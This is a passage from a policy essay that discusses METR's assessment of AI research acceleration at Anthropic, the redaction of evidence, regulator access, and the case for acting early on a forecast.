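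METR also spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Because the threshold is two, whether Anthropic has passed it depends on the choice of analysis. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published material that it already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She also notes that Anthropic staff informally report working about 12 times as fast with the company's internal models. Such reports are weak evidence, because it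 is difficult to get calibrated answers to surveys of this kind, as METR (2026) warned in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company said the information could accelerate other developers. This may well be a good reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the risk that the threshold exists to control. METR could at least say whether its findings depended on redacted material. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Readers therefore have an outside expert's judgement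 but can't see most of the evidence behind it. A regulator should ask for more, and could read the full file in confidence, as the FDA does with trade secrets.

Anthropic was right not to wait for observed results. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and the company has acknowledged that it recognised an earlier significant acceleration only afterwards. Acting on an expectation is also easier to justify when it leads to more caution. If Anthropic's forecast is wrong, it will have taken precautions too early, whereas patients will be harmed if the triage company launches its assistant expecting it to be safe and is wrong.

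It is less clear how much caution will follow. Zinner describes plans to record critical development work, test the models' alignment systematically and produce further risk reports, but Anthropic says that it is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The filing does not specify the future models, the size of the acceleration expected from them or a date, so nobody outside the company will be able to check later whether the forecast was right. Anthropic could fix this without revealing its methods by giving a regulator a dated forecast, with probabilities, to compare with what happens.
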